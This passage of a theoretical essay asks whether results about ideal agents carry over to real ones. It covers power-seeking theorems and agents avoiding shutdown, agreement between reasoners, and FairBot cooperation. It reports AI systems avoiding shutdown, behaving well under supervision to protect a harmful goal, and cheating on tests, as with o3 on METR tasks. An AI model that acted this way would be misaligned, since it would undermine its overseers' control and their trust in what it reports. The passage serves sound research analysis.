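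Theorists have proved that optimal agents tend, in a certain sense, to seek power, and have extended the result to a much wider class of agents, including some that aren't trying to do well at anything. Philosophers accept the proofs but doubt that we can learn much from them about the machines people will build.

### Two doors

Suppose an agent faces two doors and can't come back through either. The left door leads to outcome A. The right door leads to a room where the agent can choose between outcomes B and C. We don't know the agent's rewards for A, B and C, so we treat them as independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have zero probability, and each outcome has a one-in-three chance of being the best. An agent that maximises reward therefore has a two-in-three chance of taking the right door.

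An agent that ignores reward and picks one of the three outcomes at random also takes the right door two times in three. So does an agent that minimises reward, because each outcome is equally likely to be the worst. But an agent that always goes to A never takes the right door, whatever the rewards are.

The result depends on the agent choosing between outcomes. An agent that picked a door at random, without considering what lay behind it, would take the right door only half the time.

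### The theorem about optimal agents

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, extended this reasoning to Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent's surroundings. Such a process has a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which determines the next state, possibly with some randomness. Each state s has a reward R(s), and rewards shrink by a factor γ for every step the agent has to wait. Let V*(s) be the largest total reward that an agent can expect from s onwards. The power of a state is then

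POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

where E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s) because an agent already in s has no control over that reward, and the factor in front converts a total into an average per step. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 and the agent stays for ever in the outcome it reaches, A has a power of 1/2. The room with B and C has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards.

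An agent's power differs little between two states when it can easily move back and forth between them. If it can get from either state to the other in one step and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. For an agent with γ = 0.99, that is 0.01. For patient agents, large differences in power therefore come from changes that are hard to undo, such as being switched off.

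The main theorem doesn't require independent rewards. The values of any reward function, such as 10 for A, 5 for B and 0 for C, can be arranged among the outcomes in six ways. Whenever A is best, swapping the rewards of A and B makes B best. Two different arrangements stay different after the swap, so at least as many arrangements favour the right door as the left. The same argument works in larger environments if the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another, with the states relabelled.

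Exact copies are rare in complicated environments. They are much easier to find when an agent cares only about its long-run average reward, because then only where it ends up matters. In Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while surviving keeps thousands of other endings available. Avoiding the ghost is therefore best under most ways of assigning rewards to these endings. Turner and colleagues draw the same conclusion about shutdown, which modellers often represent as one state that the agent can never leave.

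An agent may usually choose the option that gives it less power. Suppose one road leads to a fork from which it can reach town A or town B, and another leads to an airport with flights to A, B and C. Flying takes slightly longer. Power here is the average value of the best town the agent can reach, so if each town's value is uniform between 0 and 1, power is about 3/4 at the airport and 2/3 at the fork. But the agent takes whichever road is better given the towns' actual values, so it goes to the airport only when C is best, or about one time in three. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a case with the same figures.

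### Replacing optimality with retargetability

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) noticed that the proof uses optimality only to show that swapping the rewards of A and B moves the agent's choice from A to B. Many agents that are far from optimal also switch, so Turner and Tadepalli assumed the switch instead of optimality.

Let θ be the setting that directs an agent, such as its reward function, and let p(left | θ) be the probability that it takes the left door. The agent is retargetable from left to right if there is some rearrangement φ such that, for every setting θ,

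if p(left | θ) > p(right | θ), then p(left | φθ) < p(right | φθ)

Each setting that favours the left door then has a partner that favours the right. If n different rearrangements produce such partners and never produce the same setting twice, each left-favouring setting has n partners of its own. So among the settings that favour one door over the other, at least n/(n + 1) favour the right. With two doors, the agent's choice can move from A to B or from A to C, so n is 2 and at least two thirds of these settings favour the right.

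The table shows the chance that various agents take the right door when the rewards are 10, 5 and 0 in some order.

| How the agent chooses | A is worth 10 | A is worth 5 | A is worth 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best outcome | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Worst outcome | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Any outcome, with better ones exponentially more likely | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 2/3 |
| Random outcome worth at least 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
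| Random outcome | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Always A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All but the last of these agents either choose only by the value of the outcomes or ignore the outcomes. They are therefore equally likely to choose A, B or C, averaged over every arrangement of the rewards. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the inequality holds for every agent whose choices depend only on the expected values of its options. The agent that always goes to A is not retargetable, because no change of setting affects its choice.

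The tendency therefore carries over exactly to agents that are far from optimal, which is rare for a property of an ideal reasoner. But the proof covers so many agents only because it assumes so little about them. An agent that picks outcomes at random "seeks power" in this sense without wanting anything, just as a blindfolded person is more likely to put a pin in Russia than in Belgium because Russia is larger on the map.

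Turner and Tadepalli also expect the tendency to appear in agents that approach a retargetable agent as they compute for longer. The reason is simple for a single reward function, which has finitely many arrangements. If the retargetable agent clearly prefers one door in each arrangement, the approximation will prefer the same door in every arrangement after some finite time. The argument doesn't establish how long that takes.

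### Why better learners may be more retargetable

Turner and Tadepalli use the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player collects treasure in a temple full of traps, to show how the tendency to seek power could grow with ability. DQN, an early deep learning algorithm for video games, never learned to leave the first room, so rewards elsewhere in the temple couldn't affect what it learned, and no rearrangement of rewards could make it leave.

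Now suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms. The first room contains a key and the others contain a sword, and each item has a different positive value. The agent will stay in the first room only if the key is worth more than the sword. Swapping the two values then makes it leave, so this algorithm is retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable, because people are impressed partly by engineers' ability to direct an algorithm to many different tasks. If so, the tendency to seek power would become stronger as practical systems improved.

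However, this depends on what the settings rearrange. Suppose only one of the five moves in the game keeps the player alive. If training attaches rewards to moves, most arrangements favour a move that kills the player, but if it attaches them to the situations the player can eventually reach, most arrangements favour survival. Anyone who applies the theorem to a real system has to know which case its training more closely resembles.

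### From reward functions to trained agents

Both theorems count reward functions, but training doesn't necessarily give an agent the goal of maximising the reward function its designers chose. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore count the goals an agent could have learned. They start with all the goals under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal, which they call the training-compatible goal set.

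For example, researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. Its behaviour in training was compatible with two goals, getting the coin and reaching the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. Shutting down earns a reward once, while carrying on lets the agent return repeatedly to certain states. Suppose a goal gives 10 points for shutting down and 0.5 points for each visit to one of these states, and the agent values its future visits to that state as much as 10 immediate ones. Carrying on is then worth 5 points, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down is worth 0.5 points and carrying on is worth 100, so the agent carries on. Neither state appeared in training, so the new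 goal fits the agent's past behaviour just as well as the old one.

If n such states are available, each provides a separate swap, so at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. With nine states, the share is at least 90%. Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions they need:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training picks this goal at random from the compatible set.
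- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The agent cares enough about the future.
- The agent can't return from the new situation to any state it saw in training.

Some of these could matter a great deal. For example, if every state carried a penalty of 1 to 2 points per visit, the penalty for shutdown would be at most 2 points, while the penalty for ten visits to any other state would be at least 10. Shutdown would then be the better choice however the penalties were arranged.

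The assumption of a random choice is even more important. The agent's behaviour in training places no limits on its rewards for new states, so the proof treats all arrangements of those rewards as equally likely. Getting the coin and reaching the end are then two orderly goals among a huge number of disorderly ones. Yet the CoinRun agent learned an orderly goal, though the wrong one. This suggests that what an agent learns in training affects how it values new situations, an effect that the assumption of a random choice leaves out.

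### From useful power to catastrophe

The theorems are often cited in arguments that advanced AI might permanently disempower humanity. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that this conclusion requires a much stronger claim than the theorems provide. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents would pursue it, and, strongest of all, that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity if they succeeded. For example, money would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank to get it, and hardly anyone tries to take over the world.

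Gallow similarly argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible shouldn't stop to gather resources, because this would delay the milk. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that countries seek power without destroying all their competitors, perhaps because they place some value on the people who live elsewhere.

The formal definition of power doesn't require that anyone else lose it. For example, an agent that wants to save whales has more power in this sense when it is better able to save them. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others. They acknowledge that nobody yet has a formal account of when power-seeking disempowers other agents.

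*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that instrumental convergence predicts little in many situations, because none of an agent's options clearly brings more power than the others. It predicts more when an agent has a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power, because an agent with control over almost everything could bring about almost any outcome it wanted. But this prediction applies mainly to agents that already have an extraordinary opportunity, and it still depends on what they would have to sacrifice to take it.

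### What counts as a different outcome

Thorstad's most damaging objection to the theorems is about how they count outcomes. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does harmless things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, and engineers could keep an agent from causing trouble by building a Dreamland for it.

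Nobody expects this to work, because a sensible agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same and value them similarly. But then the number of states doesn't determine what the agent will do, so shutdown being a single state doesn't show that the agent will avoid it. A defender of the theorems could plausibly reply that the outcomes available to an agent that stays on differ in ways that agents care about, but that is an assumption about what agents value, and the theorems were supposed to hold without any such assumption.

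Gallow asks what would follow if we knew nothing about an agent's desires. He treats its desire for each way the world could turn out as an independent random draw. For any two actions, the agent is then just as likely to prefer the first as the second. This is consistent with the two-door example, where the agent has three plans (go to A, B or C) and is equally likely to prefer either of any two, but two of the three begin with the right-hand door. Gallow therefore finds some bias towards actions that leave more choices for later.

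He also finds a bias towards actions with predictable consequences if desires follow a bell curve. A gamble mixes outcomes the agent likes with ones it dislikes, so its expected value tends to be near the average and is less likely to be the highest available. In one of his illustrations, which compares three actions with different amounts of uncertainty, the most predictable action has a 38% chance of being chosen, and the other two have chances of 33% and 29%.

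These biases can conflict. In an online discussion of his paper, a reader objected that most agents with random desires would gain control early and use it later. Gallow replied that there are more plans of this kind, but that they also tend to leave more to chance, and that he did not know which bias would be stronger. A variant of the two doors shows how the bias towards leaving less to chance could be stronger. Suppose the left door leads to a choice of two certain outcomes, and the right door to a choice of three gambles so broad that the expected value of each is almost exactly average. The agent goes left unless both certain outcomes are below average, which happens a quarter of the time, so it chooses the door with fewer options three times in four.

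The third bias Gallow finds is towards preserving one's present desires, as Bostrom predicted. He finds none towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources as such. Self-improvement may even leave more to chance, because an agent can't easily foresee what a cleverer version of itself will choose. He concludes that the biases he does find support the prediction of catastrophe only weakly, if at all.

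### How strongly training selects goals

Training doesn't pick goals at random. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad points out that the theorems assume almost nothing about an agent's designers, although designers choose rewards with care. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that it may be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. A participant in an online discussion argues that the theorems describe what we would see if we selected from a whole collection of agents, which is weaker than showing that a particular agent will probably seek power. Elstner, another participant, agrees about Turner's own theorems, but thinks Krakovna's work gives some support to the stronger claim.

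Suppose n times as many goals favour carrying on as favour shutdown, but training is w times as likely to produce any given goal that favours shutdown as any given goal that favours carrying on. The odds that the agent carries on are then n to w. With n = 2 and w = 100, the agent carries on only about 2% of the time, compared with 67% if training picked goals at random. With n = 999 and the same w, it carries on about 91% of the time. The theorems provide a lower limit on n, but they don't constrain w.

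Thorstad believes that w can grow with n. A person who could help an old woman across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her. Adding to the list of crimes increases the number of rearranged preferences that favour a crime, but it doesn't make a decent person more likely to commit one. Thorstad expects the same of a highly intelligent AI with reasonably good training. As evidence, he notes that GPT-4o rejected the idea of giving everyone tumours to cure cancer faster.

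*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason to think training could instead favour power-seeking. A system with a harmful goal might behave well while it expected its supervisors to penalise anything else. It would then earn high rewards, and training would reinforce the goal that led it to behave well. In that case w could be less than 1, and the system would be even more likely to avoid shutdown than a random choice of goals implies.

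Language models' moral judgements are weak evidence against this, because a model can identify an action as unwelcome and still take it, as o3 did when it cheated on METR's research tasks. Thorstad also distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation, and argues that those who predict catastrophe need to show that AI systems will lack one or the other. Still, neither side has estimated w, and arguments about the probable effects of training can't replace measuring them.

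### What experiments measure

The theorems compare many possible goals, while the experiments of 2025 and 2026 described in the previous section measure how particular models behave. The experiments are therefore more relevant to the theorems' assumptions than to the theorems themselves. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models rank outcomes more consistently, which gives some support to the assumption that trained agents learn goals. Hägele and colleagues found that models' failures become less coherent over long tasks, which suggests that such goals may not control behaviour reliably.

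In the Anthropic study of cheating on programming tests, giving the model permission to cheat greatly reduced its wider misbehaviour, while its rewards stayed similar. So rewards aren't the only setting that directs what a model learns, and rearranging them may not retarget the model as the theorem requires.

A more direct test would be to train many copies of a network, each with a different arrangement of the same rewards, and then put every copy in an unfamiliar situation where it could either shut down or carry on. Researchers could estimate w from the difference between the share that carried on and the n/(n + 1) expected if goals were chosen at random. This would take little compute in a small game like CoinRun. It would take a lot with a large language model, and researchers would first have to decide which outcomes the model treats as different.

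## Agreement and cooperation between reasoners

Turner and Tadepalli extended the power-seeking theorem to weaker agents by identifying which part of optimality its proof used. Theorists have also tried to extend the results that ideal reasoners can't knowingly disagree with one another and that they can cooperate in a game where cooperation looks irrational. Both results hold in some form for reasoners with limited resources, but the new versions need stronger assumptions, have weaker conclusions or require an impractical amount of computation.

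### Why ideal reasoners cannot agree to disagree

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two Bayesians can't have different estimates of the same thing if they have a common prior and their estimates are common knowledge. A common prior means they would believe the same things if they had the same information. Common knowledge means both know the two estimates, both know that both know them, and so on.

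Suppose Ann and Bob want to estimate the probability that a hidden die shows 1 or 4. A referee truthfully tells Ann whether the number is low (1 to 3) or high (4 to 6), and tells Bob whether it is at most 4. Each knows what kind of hint the other gets. The die shows 1, so Ann hears "low" and estimates 1/3, while Bob hears "at most 4" and estimates 1/2. They then take turns to announce their estimates:

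- Ann announces 1/3. Bob learns nothing, because she would have said 1/3 after either hint.
- Bob announces 1/2, so Ann learns that the number is at most 4. If her hint had been "high", she would now be certain that the die showed 4. Her hint was "low", so she stays at 1/3.
- Ann announces 1/3 again. Bob infers that her hint was "low", and changes his estimate to 1/3.

Aumann's proof starts from the set of situations in which it would be common knowledge that Ann's estimate is x and Bob's is y. Ann's estimate is x in every one of them, whatever her reasons, so her average over the set must be x. By the same reasoning, Bob's average must be y. Ann and Bob have a common prior, so their averages are the same and x equals y.

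The result doesn't depend on perfect certainty. *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) reviews later work showing that if Ann and Bob see only a small chance that one of them is lying or has misheard, their estimates can differ only slightly.

Real arguments are very different from those between ideal reasoners. In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), Aaronson imagines that Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers arriving by 2050 at 5%, and Alice replies with 90%. If both are ideal reasoners, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. Most people in her position would be pleased if he moved to 15%.

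Agreement doesn't guarantee that the reasoners have used all their evidence. Suppose Ann sees one of two fair coin tosses, Bob sees the other, and each estimates the probability that the coins match. Both say 1/2, so they agree immediately. If they had told each other what they saw, they would have known whether the coins matched.

### How many messages agreement takes

Aumann's theorem doesn't limit how long two reasoners must talk before they agree. If they had to exchange everything they knew, the theorem would have little practical relevance. Aaronson expected a result like this when he began his research, but he proved that they can agree after exchanging far less.

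He relaxes the goal slightly. Ann and Bob estimate a quantity between 0 and 1, and they need only come within ε of each other with a probability of at least 1 − δ. They take turns to announce their current estimates. When Ann announces a, Bob takes it into account and forms a new estimate b. Since b uses everything that a reveals, a is the average of b over the situations in which Ann would have announced a. It follows that, averaging over the prior,

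average of b² − average of a² = average of (b − a)²

If they still differ by more than ε with a probability of at least δ, the right-hand side is more than δε². So every message before they agree raises the average squared estimate by more than δε². This average can't exceed 1, and therefore

number of messages ≤ 1 / (δε²)

When ε and δ are both 0.1, Ann and Bob need at most 1,000 messages, however many facts each of them knows.

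An exact estimate could take many digits to write, so counting messages might understate the amount of communication. Aaronson therefore gives a version in which each message is only "high", "medium" or "low", relative to what an eavesdropper with the same prior would estimate. His limit is then 3,072 times larger, or about three million messages in the example, though he did not try to reduce that constant. In some cases, announcing estimates takes nearly 1/ε² messages even though two well-designed messages would be enough.

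The re-proof therefore replaces exact agreement with approximate and probable agreement. The probability is measured by Ann and Bob's own prior, so if that prior is badly wrong, the real situation may be one of the few in which they keep disagreeing. Li and Teng's average-case theorem for approximate predictors has the same weakness.

### How much computation agreement takes

A limit of 1,000 messages is of little use if each one takes billions of years to compose. If Ann is an ideal reasoner who considers n yes-or-no facts, she has to average over as many as 2^n situations to compose each message.

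Aaronson first had to define success for reasoners who can't do this. He requires Ann and Bob to imitate ideal Bayesians so well that a referee with unlimited computing power, who knows all the facts and reads the whole conversation, could hardly tell the difference. Agreement alone would be too weak a standard, because two people can agree immediately by ignoring all their evidence and saying 1/2.

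He assumes Ann and Bob have two subroutines. One calculates the quantity in question for any fully described situation. The other draws random situations that fit what Ann or Bob knew at the start, and each can run it from the other's point of view. They also add a little random noise to their messages. Without the noise, the right message could depend on whether Ann's exact estimate was just above or just below a threshold, which sampling couldn't determine.

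To interpret Bob's messages, Ann samples K situations that he might be in. For each of these, she samples K situations that he would think she might be in, and so on, with one level per message. A conversation of R messages therefore takes about K^R samples.

The total doesn't depend on n, which is the theoretical achievement, but it grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶). Even with ε and δ at 1/2, a very loose standard of agreement, Aaronson's bound exceeds 2^36,864 calls to the subroutines. With both at 0.1, the exponent is roughly two million times larger. He calls the procedure "not practical", though he expects others could improve it a great deal. Much of the computation is needed because Ann can't directly sample situations that fit the messages so far, so she has to draw a huge number from her original beliefs and keep the few that fit.

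The assumption about sampling may hide a further computational difficulty. If Ann's initial evidence is like the lit lamp in the earlier puzzle game, her sampling subroutine can't be fast unless P = NP. Aaronson's theorem shows that agreeing is not much harder, in its dependence on n, than forming good beliefs, which may already be intractable.

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) describes Aaronson's result as reducing the problem of taking part in a conversation to that of computing and sampling from correct beliefs, and looks for methods that are tractable from start to finish. It replaces ideal Bayesian reasoning with forms of calibration, which requires, for example, that things someone calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. People can check calibration against a record of past predictions without knowing the correct beliefs. The resulting guarantee covers performance over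 many predictions, but does not ensure that each belief matches an ideal Bayesian's.

Even tractable agreement may not lead to good decisions. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies agents who tell each other which action they expect to be best until they agree. In some problems that need very little communication to solve, this method can use an arbitrarily large number of bits. The value of the agreed action can also fall exponentially as a problem requires more communication. The two coins are a simple case of this failure, because Ann and Bob stop talking before either has said anything useful.

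### Reasoners who know they make mistakes

Hanson's *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003) allows for almost any computational limit. His "Bayesian wannabes" have a common prior and want to hold the beliefs of an ideal Bayesian, but they make errors, which can differ between situations. He requires only that their estimates satisfy a few consistency conditions that are easy to check. He calls such agents "savvy" in an earlier version in his doctoral thesis, *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*. They try to correct any overall bias they notice in themselves, and they understand some simple consequences of doing so.

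Such people can agree to disagree. If Ann always uses 3.14 for π and Bob always uses 22/7, they will calculate different areas for the same circle, and each may know exactly what the other is doing. Hanson shows that if wannabes agree to disagree about any fact, they must also agree to disagree, to a similar degree, about someone's average error.

For example, suppose Ann thinks a jar holds 900 sweets and Bob thinks it holds 700. If they know this and neither gives way, Ann must think Bob's estimates are too low on average, or Bob must think Ann's are too high. Their dispute can't be due only to different information about the jar. That average covers every situation the estimator could have been in, so nothing Ann or Bob has seen of this jar helps to calculate it.

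This version of the theorem holds for far weaker reasoners than Aaronson's does, but its conclusion is also weaker, because it identifies what the disagreement must be about without removing it. As Aaronson points out, it also gives no procedure for two wannabes who agreed about everything of the π kind to reach agreement about the jar.

### Agreement without a common prior

All these results still assume a common prior. Aaronson had thought that the communication and computation needed to reach agreement might explain why honest people disagree. After finding that neither grows with the amount people know, he concluded that the common prior was the unrealistic assumption.

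Reasoners using Solomonoff induction would have the common prior that Aumann's theorem requires if they all used the same universal computer. But the choice of computer is arbitrary, an objection Aaronson makes to a similar proposal, and the theorem would not apply to two reasoners who chose differently.

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, calculates what happens without a common prior. A person and an AI system have to agree about the value of some quantity, such as how good an outcome would be, for a task with D possible states. Each may start with a different prior. Nayebi proves that they can reach approximate agreement after a number of messages of order

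D + 1 / (ε²δ²)

With ε and δ at 0.1, the second term is 10,000. The first depends on the task. If 30 yes-or-no facts describe the state of the task, D is 2^30, or about a billion, and each additional fact doubles it. So the most striking feature of Aaronson's result, that the number of messages doesn't depend on how much there is to know, no longer holds without a common prior.

This holds even for reasoners with unlimited computing power. With limited computing power and noisy messages, Nayebi finds further slowdowns that are exponential in the number of states, tasks and agents. Nayebi also proves a lower bound, which implies that no method can avoid the difficulty when the number of tasks or agents is exponentially large.

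These limits apply to agreement in general, and a particular person and system may do much better. A system trained on human writing presumably starts with beliefs closer to ours than an arbitrary prior would be, and real tasks have structure that reduces the number of states worth discussing. Nayebi also identifies conditions that make agreement more feasible. But anyone who cites Aumann's theorem as a reason to expect capable AI systems and people to converge needs to show that such conditions hold.

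### Programs that read each other's code

The second result is about the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. Each player's points depend on both choices:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| You defect | 3 | 1 |

Defecting earns a player one more point than cooperating, whatever the other player does. If two players who reason this way play only once, each gets 1 point, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

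In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code before it chooses. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, they get 2 points each, and neither can gain by switching to a different program, because the other player's program would then defect. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium. However, adding an irrelevant comment to one of the programs makes both defect.

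Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, studies a less fragile program called FairBot. FairBot cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. A program that always defects can't exploit FairBot, because there is no valid proof that such a program will cooperate.

When FairBot plays against a copy of itself, both searches succeed. This outcome is harder to see, because each search seems to need the other to succeed first. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them answered wrongly at first.

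### How Löb's theorem produces cooperation

Löb's theorem (1955) applies to any standard proof system that can reason about its own proofs. If such a system can prove "if p is provable, then p is true", it can also prove p. This condition is easy to meet when p is "both FairBots cooperate", because FairBot's code ensures that if p has a proof, both programs will find it and cooperate.

The argument behind the theorem uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "If S has a proof, both programs cooperate."

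1. Suppose S has a proof.
2. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that S has a proof.
3. Combining S with the fact that S has a proof gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
4. Both programs find this proof and cooperate.
5. So if S has a proof, both programs cooperate. This is exactly what S states, so steps 1 to 4 have proved S.
6. Since S now has a proof, both programs cooperate.

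Mihály Bárász and colleagues used this kind of reasoning in 2014 to show that a family of such agents would cooperate. But their agents could search through proofs of any length, so no computer could run them.

A real FairBot must stop searching eventually, say after checking all proofs of up to k characters. This creates two problems for the argument. The proof in step 3 must now fit within k characters, or the programs won't find it. And the obvious way to prove what the other FairBot does, tracing its whole search, would take a proof far longer than k characters.

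### Löb's theorem with a limit on proof length

Critch solves this by putting a limit into the sentence as well. For each k, let S(k) be "If S(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, both programs cooperate", where g(k) is much smaller than k, such as √k. The six steps are the same for every k, so one general argument covers all large values. To apply it to a particular k, the proof only has to include that number, which takes about log₂ k binary digits, or 333 digits for k = 10^100. The proof of S(k) therefore grows much more slowly than g(k), and for large enough k it fits within g(k) characters.

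Step 2 adds another cost, because a proof that a certain proof exists may be longer than the original. Let E(n) be the length needed when the original has n characters. Critch's theorem requires the programs' search limit f(k) to grow faster than

E(c · log k), for every constant c

FairBot's limit is k itself. If E(n) is roughly proportional to n, which Critch thinks is reasonable for well-designed proof systems, k only has to grow faster than log k, and it does. If E(n) were 2^n, the expression would grow like a power of k and overtake FairBot's limit, so the theorem would no longer apply. Cooperation therefore carries over because proofs about proofs can be kept short, which doesn't matter when the search is unlimited.

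Critch also proves that different programs can cooperate. The main requirement is that each program cooperates whenever it finds a proof, within its limit, that the other will cooperate. The limit must now include an extra allowance that grows somewhat faster than the length of the other program. Under one choice that satisfies the theorem, the allowance is more than six million characters when the other program has length 1,000. Two such programs will cooperate if their limits are large enough, even if different people wrote them in different styles.

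### What bounded cooperation costs

The theorem doesn't specify how large is large enough. It guarantees that some threshold exists for k, and Critch gives no number.

The limit also applies to the length of proofs, not the time spent searching for them. If a proof has 1,000 characters and the system uses 50 symbols, a blind search might have to check about 10^1699 strings. FairBot would then be like AIXItl, computable but hopelessly slow. A programmer could make it try the most promising proofs first, which might make cooperation quick. But FairBot can defect only after its whole search has failed, so a single defector could keep it searching for longer than the age of the universe.

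Programs can also get this behaviour by simulation, which takes much less computation than proof search. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld described a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies its move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends after about 20 levels on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and all the others copy it. A player who always defects against this program averages 1.1 points, compared with 2 for cooperating. However, defectors can exploit it 5% of the time, whereas they can never exploit FairBot.

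In the ideal version, programs that read each other's code can cooperate by reasoning about proofs. Practical versions of such programs can also cooperate, but they do not need to reason about proofs to do so.

Cooperation is also only one possible outcome when programs can read each other's code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that any equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when players submit programs, because they can submit programs that ignore their opponents. If your opponent's program always defects, you can't do better than submit one that always defects too.

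### Language models as programmers

Language models can now play these games by writing the programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models submitted programs that could read their opponents' code, in games including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a repeated version of it. Some strategies were cooperative, some maximised the model's own score, and some were deceptive. We would expect this variety if the games have several equilibria and the theory gives no way to choose among them.

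The experiments test whether models can find cooperative programs, not whether Critch's theorem applies to the models themselves. A submitted program is short enough for another program to analyse, but a language model has billions of weights, and nobody knows how to prove that one will cooperate in a given situation. A FairBot playing directly against a language model would therefore find no proof and defect.

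Two copies of the same model could use Tennenholtz's simpler test instead, since it is easy to check that two files of weights are identical. But a model's behaviour also depends on its prompt, so the copies would have to compare their prompts too, and a single changed word would make them different programs.

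## Proposed tests for whether a property carries over

Critch's theorem guarantees that two FairBots will cooperate if their search limits are large enough, but it doesn't specify how large. Many results about practical reasoners similarly show that a program with enough computing power ends up doing what the ideal does. Several proposed tests of whether a property carries over rely on such results, and they give the wrong answer when the computing power required is more than anyone could ever have.

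### Answers that eventually settle

In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) propose that any ideal agent must at least be limit-computable, meaning that some program produces a series of answers that eventually settles on the ideal agent's answer. The program need not signal when it has settled. They argue that an ideal without this property would be useless as a guide to practical research, because no ordinary program could approach it.

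For example, no general method can determine whether a given program will ever stop, but the answer is limit-computable. A procedure can run the program, answering "no" at first and switching to "yes" if the program stops. The answer changes at most once and ends up right. But even after a trillion steps of "no", no general method can determine whether the "no" is final.

Ties between actions are one obstacle to approximating AIXI. If two actions are worth exactly 0.5 each, a program might estimate them at 0.49 and 0.51, then at 0.501 and 0.499, and keep changing which one it ranks higher forever. Leike and Hutter avoid this by accepting any action within a small margin of the best, so the program never has to detect an exact tie.

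The other obstacle alone makes the original AIXI fail the requirement, at least for some choices of universal computer. When the agent has an endless future, Hutter's definition counts only the rewards in futures that last for ever. An agent that maximises this quantity would choose a reward of 0.01 followed by an eternity without reward over a reward of 1 followed by the end of the world. No program can confirm that a future lasts for ever by simulating more and more of it. Leike and Hutter therefore count every reward the agent receives before its world ends, and prove that a near-optimal version of this agent is limit-computable. It would take the reward of 1, so the repair also changed how the ideal agent behaves.

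Limit-computability is at most a necessary condition for a property to carry over. Code-breaking passes this test easily, because trying every key breaks a cipher with a short key in a finite number of steps. But practical predictors can't break secure codes.

An answer that settles in the limit can be anything at a given time. Reviewers raise this problem in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. One of the papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Inductive Coherence*, describes a program whose degrees of belief in mathematical statements become coherent in the limit. An external reviewer objects that someone who has to act now can't tell how close the program's current answer is to its final one, and suspects that no algorithm could determine this. An internal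 reviewer adds that the program may be certain of something it hasn't proved, as long as more computing would eventually correct it. A program could therefore satisfy the theorem and still be badly overconfident every time someone used it.

### Limits that mislead

The philosopher of science John Norton explained in *Approximation and Idealization* (2012) why a limit can be a poor guide to the things that approach it. He uses "approximation" to mean an inexact description of a real system, not a reasoner that a machine could run. He uses "idealisation" to mean a separate system, often imaginary, some of whose properties provide an inexact description of the real one.

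One of his examples is an ellipsoid, a shape like a rugby ball. If it is 2 units wide and 2 units long, it is a sphere, and its surface area divided by its volume is 3. Stretching it to 20 units long while keeping its width the same lowers this ratio to about 2.37, and further stretching brings it ever closer to 3π/4, or about 2.356. An ellipsoid stretched without end becomes an infinite cylinder, but the cylinder's ratio is 2. Using the cylinder to predict the ratio of a very long ellipsoid would therefore give an answer about 15% too low.

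Code-breaking has a similar gap. Suppose a predictor can try 2^b keys, and consider only ciphers with no weakness that would shorten the search. The predictor breaks those with keys of up to b bits. Compare two claims:

- For every key length, there is a budget that is large enough.
- There is a budget that is large enough for every key length.

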